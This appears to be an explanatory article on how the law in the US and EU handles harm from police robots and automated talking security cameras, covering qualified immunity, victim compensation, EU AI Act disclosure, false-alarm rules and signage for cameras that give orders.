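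People harmed by a police robot may have trouble getting compensation in American courts. A doctrine called qualified immunity protects officers unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which often means that a court has decided a nearly identical case. For example, an earlier ruling that police couldn't release a dog on someone who was lying down didn't help a man who had been sitting with his arms raised. A new kind of robot would give officers many more ways to argue that their case was different. The paper therefore proposes a way to compensate victims outside the courts.

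This could work well for a broken foot, because the victim wouldn't have to prove which officer or company was at fault. But paying from public funds might give the police less reason to prevent future injuries, unless the money came from their own budget.

### Warnings that hardly any law covers

Most of these rules don't apply to private talking cameras. An owner can tell people to leave private property and can generally threaten to call the police if they don't. The law usually treats these warnings the same whether the owner shouts them from a window or software plays them to 50 people a night.

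In the EU, the GDPR covers the pictures, but a spoken warning probably doesn't affect someone enough to fall under Article 22. The AI Act's list of police uses applies to police forces and those acting for them, so it mostly leaves out a warehouse owner's security company. Since August 2026 the Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An automated voice meant to pass for a live guard might break this rule, although a company could argue that people aren't interacting with a loudspeaker that can't process replies.

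Since 2019, California has had a law against some undisclosed bots, but it covers only attempts to sell something or influence a vote. Laws against impersonating a police officer usually wouldn't apply either, because a voice can threaten "immediate action" without claiming to be the police.

The call to the police is easier to regulate. Knowingly making a false report is often a crime, but the owner of a faulty camera can truthfully say he believed its alert. Many American cities charge owners for repeated false alarms, which gives owners a reason to fix their systems, but only after those systems have sent officers to confront innocent people. Since 2000, Salt Lake City has required an eyewitness to confirm most burglar alarms before police respond. Other cities could similarly require a person to check a talking camera's live video before its software can call the police.

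A check like that would not help someone who obeys a mistaken warning. Suppose a camera covers part of a public pavement because the installer drew its area a metre too wide, and it tells anyone waiting there for a night bus to move on. The owner has no right to make them leave, but most would probably go without finding that out. The police would never hear about it, and there would be no penalty to appeal. A city could at least require the owner to put up a sign with a name, a phone number and a map of the area where the camera may give orders.
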